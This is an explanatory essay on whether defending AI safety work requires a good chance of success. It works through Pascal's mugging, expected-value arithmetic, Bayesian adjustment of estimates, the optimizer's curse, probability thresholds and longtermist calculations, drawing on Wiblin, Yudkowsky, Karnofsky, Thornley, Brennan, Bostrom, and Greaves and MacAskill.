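# Should the case for AI safety work depend on a good chance of success?

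## Two ways to defend work that may fail

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns the danger that people will build systems more capable than themselves, fail to give those systems goals compatible with human welfare, and lose control of them. In the worst case, humanity would die out or be permanently disempowered. Researchers disagree about how likely that is, and at least as much about whether anyone could prevent it.

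The disagreement about prevention affects how people can justify the work. Someone who thinks the problem can be solved can argue that safety research will probably reduce the danger, much as a doctor defends a promising treatment. Those who expect the effort to fail can't argue this, so they usually say that so much is at stake that even a poor chance is worth taking.

Both defences appeared in December 2015 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Critics had been dismissing AI safety research as a "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff seems to oblige a person to pay. Robert Wiblin, a writer in the effective altruism movement, had grown tired of hearing this. Wiblin (2015), in *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*,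 replied that the charge missed the reasons people in the field had for their work. Most of them, he wrote, thought their chance of affecting the outcome was low but real, like that of a voter, a malaria researcher or someone helping to contain Ebola.

Some readers thought the critics had a point. One said that most of the arguments they heard for reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss) were of the kind Wiblin disowned. Another quoted a New Yorker profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which gave his calculation that even the tiniest reduction in extinction risk would be immensely valuable. This reader predicted that such arguments would keep provoking the objection.

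A commenter made three points in reply. First, Bostrom probably thought the collective safety effort had a better than 1% chance of reaching its goal, which would be high enough that the case for it is not a Pascal's mugging. Second, the argument from enormous stakes was "a fallback position", useful against someone who thinks the work will almost certainly fail. The commenter could "see the temptation" to rely on it, but wrote that "instead we should argue that we can likely solve the problem". Third, it was not clear that one should always refuse a Pascal's mugging, and if one should, the reason might only be that there are better ways to seek enormous returns than paying the mugger.

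In that last remark, the commenter was advising which argument to present, and did not think the fallback unsound. A person can accept an argument and still think it a poor one to give an audience.

### The two arguments

Neither Wiblin nor the commenter set the two defences out premise by premise. The argument from likely success runs roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI may bring about a catastrophe unless people work to prevent it.
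2. With enough work, people can probably prevent it.
3. When people can probably prevent a grave harm at a bearable cost, the work is worth doing.
4. So AI safety work is worth doing.

The fallback argument starts from the same danger and then goes another way:

1. Advanced AI may bring about a catastrophe unless people work to prevent it.
2. The work will probably fail, but it raises the chance of prevention by some amount above zero.
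3. The catastrophe would be so bad that even this small rise, multiplied by what it would save, outweighs the cost of the work.
4. An action is worth doing when its benefit, weighted by probability in this way, outweighs its cost, however small the probability.
5. So AI safety work is worth doing.

The argument from likely success depends on the claim that people can probably prevent the catastrophe. Evidence about technical progress, the time available, and the competence of governments and companies is relevant to that claim. The size of the loss hardly matters, as long as it is grave. The fallback argument requires only a tiny chance of success, which few critics will bother to contest. They will instead dispute how bad the catastrophe would be and whether multiplying a tiny chance by a vast loss is a sound way to make decisions.

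The commenter, however, used two different standards without remarking on it. A chance of success above 1% was enough to escape Pascal's mugging, but the public case required success to be "likely". A project with a 10% or 20% chance of success meets only the first standard, so a defense that relies on "probably" doesn't cover it.

### Expected value and the mugger

The multiplication in the fallback argument comes from expected value theory. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Under this theory, a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving a thousand people is as good as saving ten people for certain. If safety work raises the probability of a good outcome by Δp, and V is the difference in value between that outcome and a catastrophe, the expected benefit is Δp × V. The work is worth doing if Δp × V exceeds what the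 same people and money could achieve elsewhere, which is possible even with a small Δp if V is large enough. Most people accept some version of this reasoning when they buy insurance or fasten a seatbelt.

Pascal's mugging seems to break the rule. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to kill 3^^^^3 people, a number (in a notation for repeated exponentiation) far too large to write out in digits. The victim thinks the threat is almost certainly empty. But at any ordinary small probability, the expected loss is still far greater than five dollars, and if the victim lowers the probability, the stranger can name a bigger number. Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay, and a commenter in Wiblin's thread recalled talks in which he disavowed the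 tiny-probability case for safety work. Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) is a short dialogue in which a mugger talks Blaise Pascal out of his wallet. The historical Pascal had argued for belief in God from an infinite reward, but Bostrom's mugger says his own powers are finite, which rules out the reply that infinity causes the problem.

*If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either* (Wiblin, 2012) describes people Wiblin had met who took the story as a reason to distrust expected value calculations about extremely small chances of enormous payoffs, and who therefore rejected careers in existential risk. Wiblin agreed that such calculations need correcting, both for cognitive biases and because impressive estimates tend to shrink on a second look. But he disagreed that work on existential risk belonged in the same category as the mugger's offer.

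### Four probabilities

Whether it belongs there depends on a probability, and people often use the wrong one. The *catastrophe probability*, which people in the field often write as p(doom), is the chance that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. The *success probability* is the chance that the whole safety effort, or one named route within it, achieves its goal. A team's *marginal contribution* is how much its participation changes the probability of a good outcome. *One person's share* is the part of that change due to a single member, which is the figure that matters to someone choosing a career.

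A high probability of catastrophe does not answer the charge that AI safety work is a Pascal's mugging, although people often cite it as an answer. The philosopher Elliott Thornley illustrates why in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (2026). In his story, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven on heads and to hell on tails. A stranger in an alley offers to fix the coin in exchange for your wallet. You think he is almost certainly lying, but the coin will decide the fate of so many people that the expected value still favors paying. When you object that this looks like a Pascal's mugging, he answers that it can't be one, because the chance of hell is 50%. That answer should persuade nobody, because the relevant probability is the chance that paying him changes the outcome, and he almost certainly can't change it, however likely hell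 is.

Thornley's point also answers a reader in the 2015 thread who argued that a mugging has to involve supernatural powers and that extinction risks don't. Those powers only serve to make the probability tiny. A participant in the discussion of Thornley's post observed that the case works just as well with an asteroid that has a 50% chance of hitting Earth.

Thornley himself thinks an individual's chance of averting an AI catastrophe is "high, or at least high enough", because events are still unsettled and his readers are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This is thin support for an estimate. Short chains of acquaintance connect a great many people to a president, and they don't show how often a message gets through or changes anything when it does.

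The answer also depends on whether an individual or a government is asking. A commenter replied to Thornley that the argument is often about what society or the American government should do. In that case a high probability of catastrophe largely answers the charge, because it is much easier to accept that a government could substantially lower the risk than that one person could. The discussion ended in agreement on this. Another commenter pointed out that many tiny contributions can add up. If a vast number of people each refuse to act because their own effect is tiny, together they may lose a large and nearly certain gain, so the rule they followed seems like a bad one. The same commenter conceded that a group deciding how to use its members is in a somewhat different position from one person deciding alone.

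### Wiblin's example

In his 2015 post, Wiblin put numbers on nearly all of this. He imagined someone in the field who holds the beliefs in the first three rows of this table. The last two rows follow from those by multiplication and division.

| Belief or result | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity creates a "superintelligence" within 100 years | 10% | A condition for the danger to arise |
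| Researchers can solve the safety problem if they work harder and earlier | 30% | Success probability |
| Five suitable people, starting now and working for their whole careers, raise that figure by a hundredth of itself | 0.3 percentage points | The team's marginal contribution, if superintelligence arrives |
| The team makes the difference: 10% × 0.3% | 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,300 | The team's marginal contribution overall |
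| One member makes the difference: 0.03% ÷ 5 | 0.006%, or about 1 in 17,000 | One person's share |

These figures are illustrative and date from 2015, so they are not current estimates. Wiblin said it was completely reasonable for readers to find them far too optimistic, and asked only that such readers argue about the numbers.

The table does not include a probability of catastrophe. Multiplying the 10% chance of superintelligence by the 70% chance of failure gives 7%, but this is the probability of catastrophe only if every failure ends in one. Wiblin did not claim that. He counts his team as succeeding if it makes an AI "significantly more aligned with human values", which covers much more than survival.

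The least certain number is the hundredth. Wiblin defended it with a rough check. Five people would have increased the effort at the time by 20%, which implies a field of about 25. If success rose in proportion to effort, the team's contribution would be 0.6%, twenty times his figure. A much lower figure is still sensible, because the relevant comparison is with everyone who will work on the problem over the century, and most of them had not yet started. Five people are far less than a fifth of the field today. Wiblin also acknowledged that the overall effect might be negative, because early work could do harm, or that waiting might be wiser. The calculation would need another term to account for either possibility.

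The example does show that the argument doesn't need astronomical stakes. If failure would kill everyone, and we count only the roughly seven billion people then alive, a share of 0.006% is worth about 420,000 lives in expectation. Like the fallback argument, this calculation multiplies a small chance by a large loss, but the chance is within the range people act on elsewhere, and the loss doesn't include trillions of hypothetical future beings. The calculation doesn't follow the commenter's advice either, because the problem in Wiblin's example has only a 30% chance of being solved, which is well short of "likely".

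Wiblin ended his post with four possibilities. Safety work might prove unnecessary because the fears rest on a misunderstanding, fairly straightforward in the time available, a close call that depends on how hard people work and when they start, or almost impossible. He thought people had done too little focused work to know which. The argument from likely success is available if the problem is fairly straightforward, but only the fallback argument is left if it is almost impossible. Neither argument suits a close call especially well, and the natural question in that case is how much difference the next team would make.

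The three main positions on how to defend the work correspond fairly closely to these last possibilities. On the threshold view, people should defend safety work only if its chance of success exceeds some minimum. Those who accept the fallback argument hold that even a small chance of success is reason enough when the stakes are this large. Others hold that people should defend the improvement in the odds, whether those odds start out good or bad.

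## The view that success must be reasonably likely

Yudkowsky, who coined the term "Pascal's mugging", did not want to defend his own work with that kind of argument. By 2013 he was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studied how to build "Friendly AI", an advanced system whose goals would be good for people. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse* (2013), he wrote that a person who stakes their whole life on a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge prize is "almost certainly doomed in practice".

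A reader jokingly agreed that such a person is doomed, 9,999 times out of 10,000. The point is fair, because a small chance of winning means losing nearly every time, and expected value theory already takes this into account. Yudkowsky needs another reason for refusing the bet, and he gave two.

One reason is that options with a better chance of success should be available. People alive now may see advanced biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, any of which could settle what becomes of humanity. Yudkowsky argued that if one way of influencing that outcome has only a tiny chance of working, there should be another with a larger chance and an equally large effect. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), he wrote that anyone born before the arrival of superhuman AI should expect a "smorgasbord of opportunities" to affect the future. A 1-in-20 chance of achieving an outcome has 50,000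 times the expected value of a 1-in-a-million chance of achieving the same outcome, so a person who can take either should take the first, whether or not tiny chances count.

But this reason lapses if every available route is poor. Yudkowsky conceded in the earlier of the two posts that ordinary good works could not justify giving up even a tiny chance of lowering existential risk. He just thought that nobody should have to rely on one. (By 2022 he had come to expect failure, and he then defended a different standard.)

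He gave the other reason during a 2013 debate with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He argued that people who say it doesn't matter how small a probability is have stopped responding to evidence and excused themselves from answering criticism. If a critic shows that a research plan is a hundred times less likely to work than its backers thought, those who had claimed a 10% chance must now defend 0.1%, and some of them will leave. Backers who rely on the fallback argument can carry on as before, because they never needed the larger number. This seems the best reason for wanting a minimum, and it holds even if the fallback argument is valid.

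### Fermi's "remote possibility"

Requiring a minimum chance of success tempts people to bias their estimates of that chance. Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with a story from Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard was trying to persuade Enrico Fermi that a nuclear chain reaction, and so a nuclear weapon, might be possible. Fermi replied "Nuts!" When Szilard and their colleague Isidor Rabi asked him why, Fermi said there was a remote possibility that uranium emits neutrons when it splits, which could perhaps lead to a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

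Rabi seems to be multiplying a modest probability by an enormous loss, in which case the story would support expected value reasoning. Yudkowsky thought the mistake was Fermi's estimate of ten per cent. He argued that the physics of the day led one to expect a chain reaction, and that only some fact not yet known could have ruled it out. He suspected that Fermi had picked a number that sounded properly skeptical, and that if Fermi had foreseen Rabi's reply, he would have said one per cent, or one in ten thousand, to escape the objection.

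A skeptic can reach a low estimate of success by methods that look respectable. One is to list everything that has to go right and multiply the probabilities. Ten independent steps that are each 70% likely give a 2.8% chance of success. With three independent routes like this, the chance that at least one works is about 8%, but a skeptic who lists the steps of only one route will miss this. Another method is to group the person making the case for safety work with everyone who has ever believed that the fate of the world depended on them, nearly all of whom were wrong.

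The "half-rational" person of the title keeps inventing tiny probabilities but has learned not to act on them. Someone who invents a tiny probability and then multiplies it by huge stakes may still respond to a real danger, because the two errors partly cancel. Someone who corrects only the multiplication will ignore every danger of this kind. Yudkowsky tested any rule about high stakes by asking whether following it would doom a planet that really was in trouble. He also rejected the compromise in which researchers modestly assume they are probably cranks and carry on for the small chance that they aren't. He thought that if Szilard had really believed that about himself, he would have gone off to invent better refrigerators.

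Several readers disputed the history. Uranium ore had lain in the ground for billions of years without exploding, which was some evidence against an easy chain reaction. Herbert Anderson, Fermi's young laboratory partner, later wrote that nothing then known guaranteed that neutrons would be emitted, and that physicists had to observe and measure the emission. Fermi had already proposed those measurements to Anderson. So his ten per cent may have been a reasonable guess, and it didn't stop him from running the experiment that would settle the matter.

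The warning about invented numbers still holds after this correction, but it applies to enthusiasts too. If a project deserves support at a 2% chance of success but not at 0.5%, its supporters have as strong a motive to say 2% as its critics have to say 0.5%, and usually nobody can show that either figure is wrong.

### Karnofsky's demand for evidence

Karnofsky's standard depends less on the size of the number. He had met many people who thought charities working against human extinction must be the best to support, because the stakes were so high that "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) is his reply. In one of its examples, a person can either save a drowning child for certain by ruining a $1,000 suit or spend $1,000 on medical research that, at a wild guess, would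 save two lives. Taken at face value, the guess makes the research the better choice. Karnofsky thought that any method that led to this conclusion must be giving too much weight to guesses.

His remedy was to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what one would expect of an action before seeing the estimate. Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, the best combined figure is an average of the prior's mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. A less precise estimate therefore gets less weight.

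Now apply this to the mugger. Choose units in which the value of ordinary actions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The mugger claims a value of X, and the claim is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. The prior gets a weight of 1 and the claim gets a weight of 1/X², so the combined value is

(0 × 1 + X × 1/X²) ÷ (1 + 1/X²) = X/(X² + 1).

For large X this is almost exactly 1/X, so a bigger promise is worth less. The usual way of being cautious is to say there is a 99.99% chance that the claim is nonsense and to count what remains. The results are very different:

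| Claimed value X | After assuming a 99.99% chance of nonsense | After Karnofsky's adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.000001 |

A mugger can always beat the first method, severe as it looks, by naming a larger number. Under Karnofsky's adjustment, a larger number only weakens the mugger's case.

The result depends on assuming that the error grows with the claim. If someone claims a value of 1,000 and has evidence good enough to bring the error down to 1, the same formula gives 500, half a million times the figure in the table. So the adjustment penalizes poor evidence, and it reduces large claims much less when the evidence is good. Karnofsky's rule of thumb was that the more action someone asks of him, the more evidence he requires.

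The philosopher Toby Ord, a founder of the charity-recommending group Giving What We Can, replied that he agreed with adjusting estimates but not with the shape of the prior. A normal distribution gives extreme values almost no probability. Ord thought that neither it nor its logarithmic version was right for the mugger's case, and if extreme values are more common than these distributions imply, the discount can be much smaller. Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much the prior matters even for ordinary charities. He started from a published estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed it came from the top 5% of charities. He calculated that a typical charity would spend about $260 per life saved if most charities fall within a tenfold range of cost-effectiveness, but about $4,500 if they span a ten-thousandfold range. Neither GiveWell nor its critics had the data to determine which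 range was right, and there is even less data for AI safety.

*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013) answered Karnofsky at length, and in the discussion he said that he agreed with the title and always had. He thought that a vast possible benefit neither disqualified a charity nor showed that it was a good one. Such a charity deserved support if, and only if, it could argue convincingly that its work was likely to make a difference. It was not enough to argue that even a tiny chance of success would have a high expected value. He also explained what could be wrong with comparing a one-in-10-billion chance of saving 10^30 lives with an even chance of saving one. The one-in-10-billion estimate may be too high, and the comparison may leave out other consequences of either action. It may also undervalue saving one person, who goes on to help others and so also has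 some small chance of an enormous effect.

Karnofsky is unusual among those who think success must be reasonably likely, because he didn't name a minimum probability. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether MIRI's case was good enough. But both thought the fallback argument was not enough on its own, and both wanted safety researchers to show why their work might succeed.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

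Speculative estimates also deserve distrust when nobody is shading the numbers. When a donor compares many charities and picks the one with the highest estimated benefit, some of the estimates will be too high and others too low, and the winner's is more likely than the rest to be too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler 2006) gave this effect its name. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates are right on average, with random errors whose standard deviation is 1. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will expect an average gain of 0.85, although the actual gain is zero.

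The pseudonymous blogger titotal gives a more familiar example in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026). Program A would save 350 lives and program B would save 400. An evaluator overestimates A by 100 lives and B by 10, so A appears to save 450 and B 410. The donor chooses A, expecting it to save 450 lives, but it saves 350, which is 50 fewer than B would have saved.

Choosing the option with the highest estimate favors uncertain options, since their estimates have more room to come out much too high. titotal simulated a choice among 30 programs, half of them well studied and half speculative. Both kinds were equally good on average, and their true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for the well-studied programs and 200 for the speculative ones. An evaluator who took the highest estimate chose a speculative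 program 93% of the time, and this was usually a mistake. Ignoring the speculative programs saved nearly twice as many lives.

The correction is to multiply each estimate by

1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true effects)²),

assuming that the average program does nothing. Here the factor is 0.8 for the well-studied programs and 0.2 for the speculative ones, so an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200 in one case and 50 in the other. This is the same adjustment that Karnofsky used on the mugger. With a spread of 1 for true effects and X for errors, the factor is 1/(1 + X²), and multiplying it by the claimed value X gives his formula again.

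A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* worried that this might apply to AI safety, because the value of safety research is far less certain than the short-term benefits of giving cash to poor households. The worry is reasonable, but the size of the correction is hard to know. It depends on the ratio of the two spreads. If the true effects of speculative programs had a spread of 400 lives instead of 100, their factor would rise to 0.8 and they would deserve no extra discount. Defenders of AI safety work can argue that its effects vary widely in this way, because some of the work may matter enormously and much of it not at all. A commenter on titotal's post similarly objected that causes differ so much that the curse is a minor problem. But the evidence for those large differences comes mostly from the same kind of speculative estimate.

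Evaluators of ordinary charities can at least start from an experiment. GiveWell multiplies the measured benefit of deworming children by 0.13, largely because the evidence comes from follow-ups to a single trial. Nobody can run a trial to measure whether AI safety work prevents extinction. A commenter from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of that work, said the optimizer's curse is a problem for that organization too, and is one reason it divides money among several outlooks instead of giving it all to the one with the highest estimate.

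The optimizer's curse supports Karnofsky's demand for evidence, but not a minimum probability of success. Correcting for it would barely change a well-measured 1-in-a-million chance, but might considerably change a guess of 30%.

### Whose chance has to be large?

A reader of Yudkowsky's 2013 post was thinking of giving $100 to MIRI. The reader believed that MIRI reduced existential risk by a respectable amount and that $100 would slightly raise its chance of success. Yudkowsky said it wasn't a mistake to multiply that tiny increase by all the good it might do, and the reader sent the money.

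Yudkowsky repeats his answer in a clarification at the end of the post. The rule against multiplying tiny probabilities by large impacts applies to whole projects and to whole routes by which history might reach a good outcome, not to each added dollar. When a large effort will either succeed or fail, each small part of it must account for very little of the probability. If a billion-dollar effort has a 10% chance of success, the average dollar buys one chance in 10 billion. He would call the reasoning Pascal's wager only if the whole route had a tiny probability and someone used the size of the payoff to shut down further discussion of where the next dollar should go.

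This is a sensible revision, but an approach can be promising even if a particular organization pursuing it is unlikely to succeed. Yudkowsky and a critic argued about this in 2013, over an estimate from a talk in support of MIRI. The talk gave an 80% chance of advanced AI, an 80% chance that it would kill everyone without safeguards, a 40% chance that people would manage to build safeguards, and a 30% chance that current work would be the reason. Their product is between 7% and 8%. Yudkowsky didn't endorse every number, but he thought a 7% chance of a large benefit was an ordinary reason to act, and compared it to founding an internet company.

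The critic disputed the last figure, which requires a donor to be 30% confident that humanity survives with this organization and dies without it. The critic doubted that any donor was so sure. Yudkowsky thought 30% was arguably too low, since hardly anyone else had been working on the problem. If the figure is 1%, the total falls to about 1 in 400, and at 0.1% it falls to about 1 in 4,000. In the same exchange, Yudkowsky had promised to disown the talk if it gave Friendly AI no better than a 1-in-2,000 chance of saving the world, because he did not take up long-term projects at such odds.

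Deciding what counts as a "whole route" raises a similar difficulty. On Wiblin's illustrative figures from 2015, the chance that superintelligence arrives and researchers make it safe is 3%, while his team of five has about a 1-in-3,300 chance of making the difference. If the threshold is 1 in 2,000, the field passes but the team within it fails. Under Yudkowsky's clarification, the test applies to the field. But a supporter can then make almost any hopeless project pass by describing it as part of something larger. The test needs a rule against this, and Yudkowsky didn't give one. Perhaps efforts should count as one route only if they depend on each other to succeed.

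### Elections, aircraft and asteroids

People often act on small chances without anyone calling them victims of Pascal's mugging. In a 2012 post, Wiblin estimated that a volunteer in an American presidential campaign has between a 1-in-100,000 and a 1-in-10-million chance of swinging the result. He had never heard anyone dismiss campaigning just because it combines a low probability with a high payoff, though critics may say that the candidates are too alike or the chance is too small to bother with. He guessed that a talented person who devoted a whole career to averting a global catastrophe would have a chance of success one or two orders of magnitude lower than the volunteer's, for a payoff many orders of magnitude larger.

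That puts the career's odds between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion. Wiblin's 2015 example gave 1 in 17,000, which is 60 to 60,000 times as high. He didn't present either figure as a measurement, and the examples differ in detail, but the gap shows how little anyone should rely on a single number here. The election estimate is much more reliable because there are vote totals and counts of active campaigners to base it on.

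In an election with N voters, the chance of casting the deciding vote is roughly k/N, where k is between 1 and 10 depending on how close the race is. If the better party would benefit each of N citizens by an average amount b, the expected benefit of voting for it is (k/N) × N × b, or k × b, which doesn't depend on the size of the electorate. Requiring at least a 1 in a million chance of success would therefore rule out voting for the public good in a large country but allow it in a small one, even though the expected benefit is the same in both.

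Safety engineers work with similarly low odds. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and a failure almost never leads to a fatal crash because an airliner can land on its other engine. Pilots still rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one before every takeoff, and passengers want them to.

Wiblin used the election comparison to argue against any minimum probability of success. Under such a minimum, one person with a chance x of success may have to refuse a project that a group of 100 people, with a chance of about 100x, should accept. Yudkowsky's clarification answers this objection fairly well, as it does the cases of voting and flying. An election is certain to produce a winner, and aviation safety as a whole plainly prevents crashes, so in both cases the collective effort has a high chance of mattering and only each person's share is small.

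Asteroid defense is a harder case for Yudkowsky's view. The chance that an asteroid large enough to end civilization hits Earth in a given century is roughly 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million, so even a perfect program to detect and deflect asteroids has at most about a 1-in-a-million chance of preventing such a collision this century. Asteroid defense as a whole fails any test he proposed, yet most people think someone should watch for dangerous asteroids.

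He could reply that AI safety is a better use of money than asteroid defense, which is his argument from better bets. That would only rank the two, and would give no reason to think asteroid defense is itself a mistake. More helpfully, he said in the comments on his 2013 post that if a small chance were a very well-defined number, as it can be for an asteroid, he would be more tempted to group it with similar risks and work on stopping them together. Astronomers have counted asteroids and can calculate their orbits. The mugging, then, may be objectionable less because the mugger's probability is so small than because no evidence supports it, which is close to Karnofsky's view.

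AI safety is not much like either case. Its defenders usually claim probabilities far above 1 in a million, and they have far less evidence for them than astronomers have for their estimates.

### The chance of making things worse

Thornley argues that a high probability of catastrophe does not answer the charge of mugging, which is a problem for a common defense of AI safety work. In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, Ozy Brennan reports that people who work in AI safety, when asked how likely human extinction is within a decade, say 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. Brennan's own guess is about 1%, which is roughly the chance that a given person has red hair and so too high to require Pascal's reasoning. But these are all probabilities of catastrophe. A commenter who works in AI safety pointed out that a typical person's influence on the risk may be vanishingly small even if the risk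 itself isn't.

Brennan's conclusion is more defensible than the argument might make it seem, because it is mostly about regulation. A government has good reason to regulate a technology if the people building it say it might kill everyone, even if one person can do little about it.

Thornley answered that individuals have a high enough chance of success because they can reach the people in charge. A commenter on his post agreed, saying from experience that policymakers readily take meetings, that many already distrust the technology companies, and that one conversation with an official or a staff member does more than almost any other intervention. The commenter offered no evidence for the last claim. A critic contrasted safety work with cancer research, where several breakthroughs a year reduce the burden of disease and a newcomer can judge the odds from that record. The critic said it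 is harder in AI safety both to make a difference and to know whether one has.

Thornley's story also leaves out the risk of making things worse. The stranger in the alley will either fix the coin or do nothing, so paying him can't make hell more likely. A commenter observed that AI safety is different. People in the field believe that some well-respected projects are making catastrophe more likely, and they disagree about which ones. Thornley accepted the point and said that anyone going into the field should count the chance of causing a catastrophe as well as the chance of averting one.

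Suppose that a career has a 1-in-10,000 chance of averting a catastrophe and a 1-in-12,000 chance of causing one. On balance it reduces the risk by 1 in 60,000, and a small error in either number could turn that into an increase. Higher stakes don't help. A project's value can be treated as the product of two uncertain quantities, its direction (good or bad) and its scale. If the two are independent and the direction averages out to zero, the expected value is zero however large the scale is. The fallback argument therefore needs some reason to think that the work is more likely to help than to harm, not just a chance of success above zero.

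Requiring a minimum chance of success can also overlook the risk that a project backfires. If the minimum is 20% or lower, a project with a 20% chance of success passes even if it has a 25% chance of backfiring.

### Where people have put the line

People who think that some chances are too small to act on have named quite different figures.

| Who | Figure | What they said about it |
|---|---|---|
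| The commenter on Wiblin's 2015 post | 1% | A collective effort with a better chance than this is not a Pascal's mugging |
| Yudkowsky | 1 in 1,000 | Usually small enough to drop from his calculations if the chance comes up once |
| Yudkowsky | 1 in 2,000 | Too low for him to take up a long-term project |
| Yudkowsky | 1 in 10,000 | Too low to plan a life around |
| Brennan | 1 in 10,000 | Still manageable for people who have learned to think with numbers |
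| Brennan | 1 in a billion | So small that people will mostly confuse themselves |

Yudkowsky's figures describe his own habits, and he didn't derive them from anything. He also said that a 10% chance is much too high to leave out of a major strategic decision, but that he would be uncomfortable building his life around it. He didn't explain how to reconcile this with his much lower figure of 1 in 10,000. His argument from better bets can't establish a fixed minimum, because the lowest chance worth taking depends on the alternatives.

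Brennan's reason for setting a cutoff is that people reason badly about very small probabilities. Brennan points out that someone who acted on odds of 1 in a sextillion would also have to consider whether delaying a stranger on the way home might change which child the stranger conceives, and so bring about the birth of a moral genius. This is a good reason to distrust tiny probabilities that someone has made up, but it has much less force when they come from counting votes or asteroids. It therefore supports a rule about what evidence a probability needs better than it supports a cutoff at any particular probability. Philosophers have also raised formal objections to any cutoff, whatever the reason for it.

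The choice of threshold matters less than one might expect. On Wiblin's 2015 figures, the field as a whole has a 3% chance of success, which meets every threshold in the table, while one person's career has a chance of about 1 in 17,000, which meets only the last.

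## The view that unlikely success is enough

The fallback argument can justify work with a smaller chance of success when more is at stake, but its supporters disagree about how much is at stake. Those who make the modest form of the argument count only people alive now, while those who make the strong form count everyone who would live if humanity survived, perhaps for billions of years.

About 8 billion people are alive today, and estimates of how many could live in the future range from about 10^14 (a hundred trillion) to 10^45. A supporter of the strong form can therefore accept odds of success at least 12,500 times worse than a supporter of the modest form.

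### Counting everyone who might live

The best-known calculations of the strong kind are in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). His first one leaves out space settlement and digital minds:

1. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time, for a billion years, they live 10^9 × 10^9 = 10^18 years between them.
2. At 100 years each, that makes 10^16 lives.
3. One millionth of one percentage point is 10^-6 × 10^-2 = 10^-8, or 1 in 100 million.
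4. Lowering the risk of extinction by that much saves 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives in expectation.

Bostrom gives the result as a hundred times the value of a million lives, which is the same 100 million, so the arithmetic is right. But the result holds only if humanity, after escaping this one catastrophe, lasts the full billion years. Thorstad (2023) objects in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that lasting that long would require an extraordinarily safe future.

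The second calculation starts from 10^52 lives, most of them lived by minds running on computers. Bostrom gives this figure only a 1% chance of being correct, which reduces the expected number of lives to 10^50. He then considers lowering the risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10^-20, and says this is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. That would be 10^20 lives, but 10^50 × 10^-20 is 10^30, so he has understated his result by a factor of ten billion. The error doesn't change his conclusion, which is a little worrying because it suggests that almost any number would have supported it.

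In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that the effect on the far future is the most important feature of what people do today. They assume at least a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and they estimate that $1 billion of well-chosen spending on AI safety would prevent at least 1% of those catastrophes. That spending would therefore lower the probability of such a catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000, or 1 in a trillion for each $100. They admit that no hard evidence supports these figures, but think them very conservative.

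Their main estimate of the expected number of future beings is 10^24, so $100 saves a trillion lives. The same $100 spent on malaria bednets saves 0.025 lives, at about $4,000 a life.

The expected number of future lives, like the chance of success, depends on small probabilities. A 0.01% chance that humanity fills the Milky Way adds at least 10^32 lives to the expected total, so beliefs about less ambitious futures hardly affect it. Greaves and MacAskill recognise the danger of relying entirely on such remote scenarios, so they repeat the calculation with 10^18 and 10^14 future lives. The lower figure excludes space settlement and digital minds. With that figure, $100 spent on AI safety still saves 100 lives in expectation, 4,000 times as many as the same amount spent on bednets.

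The case for asteroid detection, by contrast, depends on how many future lives one assumes. Greaves and MacAskill consider spending a further $1.2 billion to find any remaining asteroid more than 10 kilometers across. Their assumptions imply that the whole sum has about a 1 in 300 billion chance of preventing extinction. With 10^24 future lives, the spending would still save an expected 300,000 lives per $100. With 10^14, it would save only 0.00003 lives per $100, far fewer than bednets would. Even the strong form can't justify every long shot unless its supporter also accepts the more speculative estimates of how many future lives there will be.

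Greaves and MacAskill give an example of beliefs that would lead someone to prefer bednets to AI safety. This person expects 10^14 future people, puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.001%, and thinks $1 billion would remove only 0.001% of that risk. AI safety would then save 0.001 lives per $100. Greaves and MacAskill consider this combination of beliefs unreasonable, but concede that the point is contentious.

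A critic may accept all of Greaves and MacAskill's estimates and still refuse to multiply the probabilities by the number of lives at stake. Greaves and MacAskill compare saving a thousand people for certain with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but it almost certainly saves no one, and the thousand die. They grant that it seems at least permissible to save the thousand, and count this among the most plausible ways their argument might fail. They also suspect that a theory that ignores tiny chances would have worse implications.

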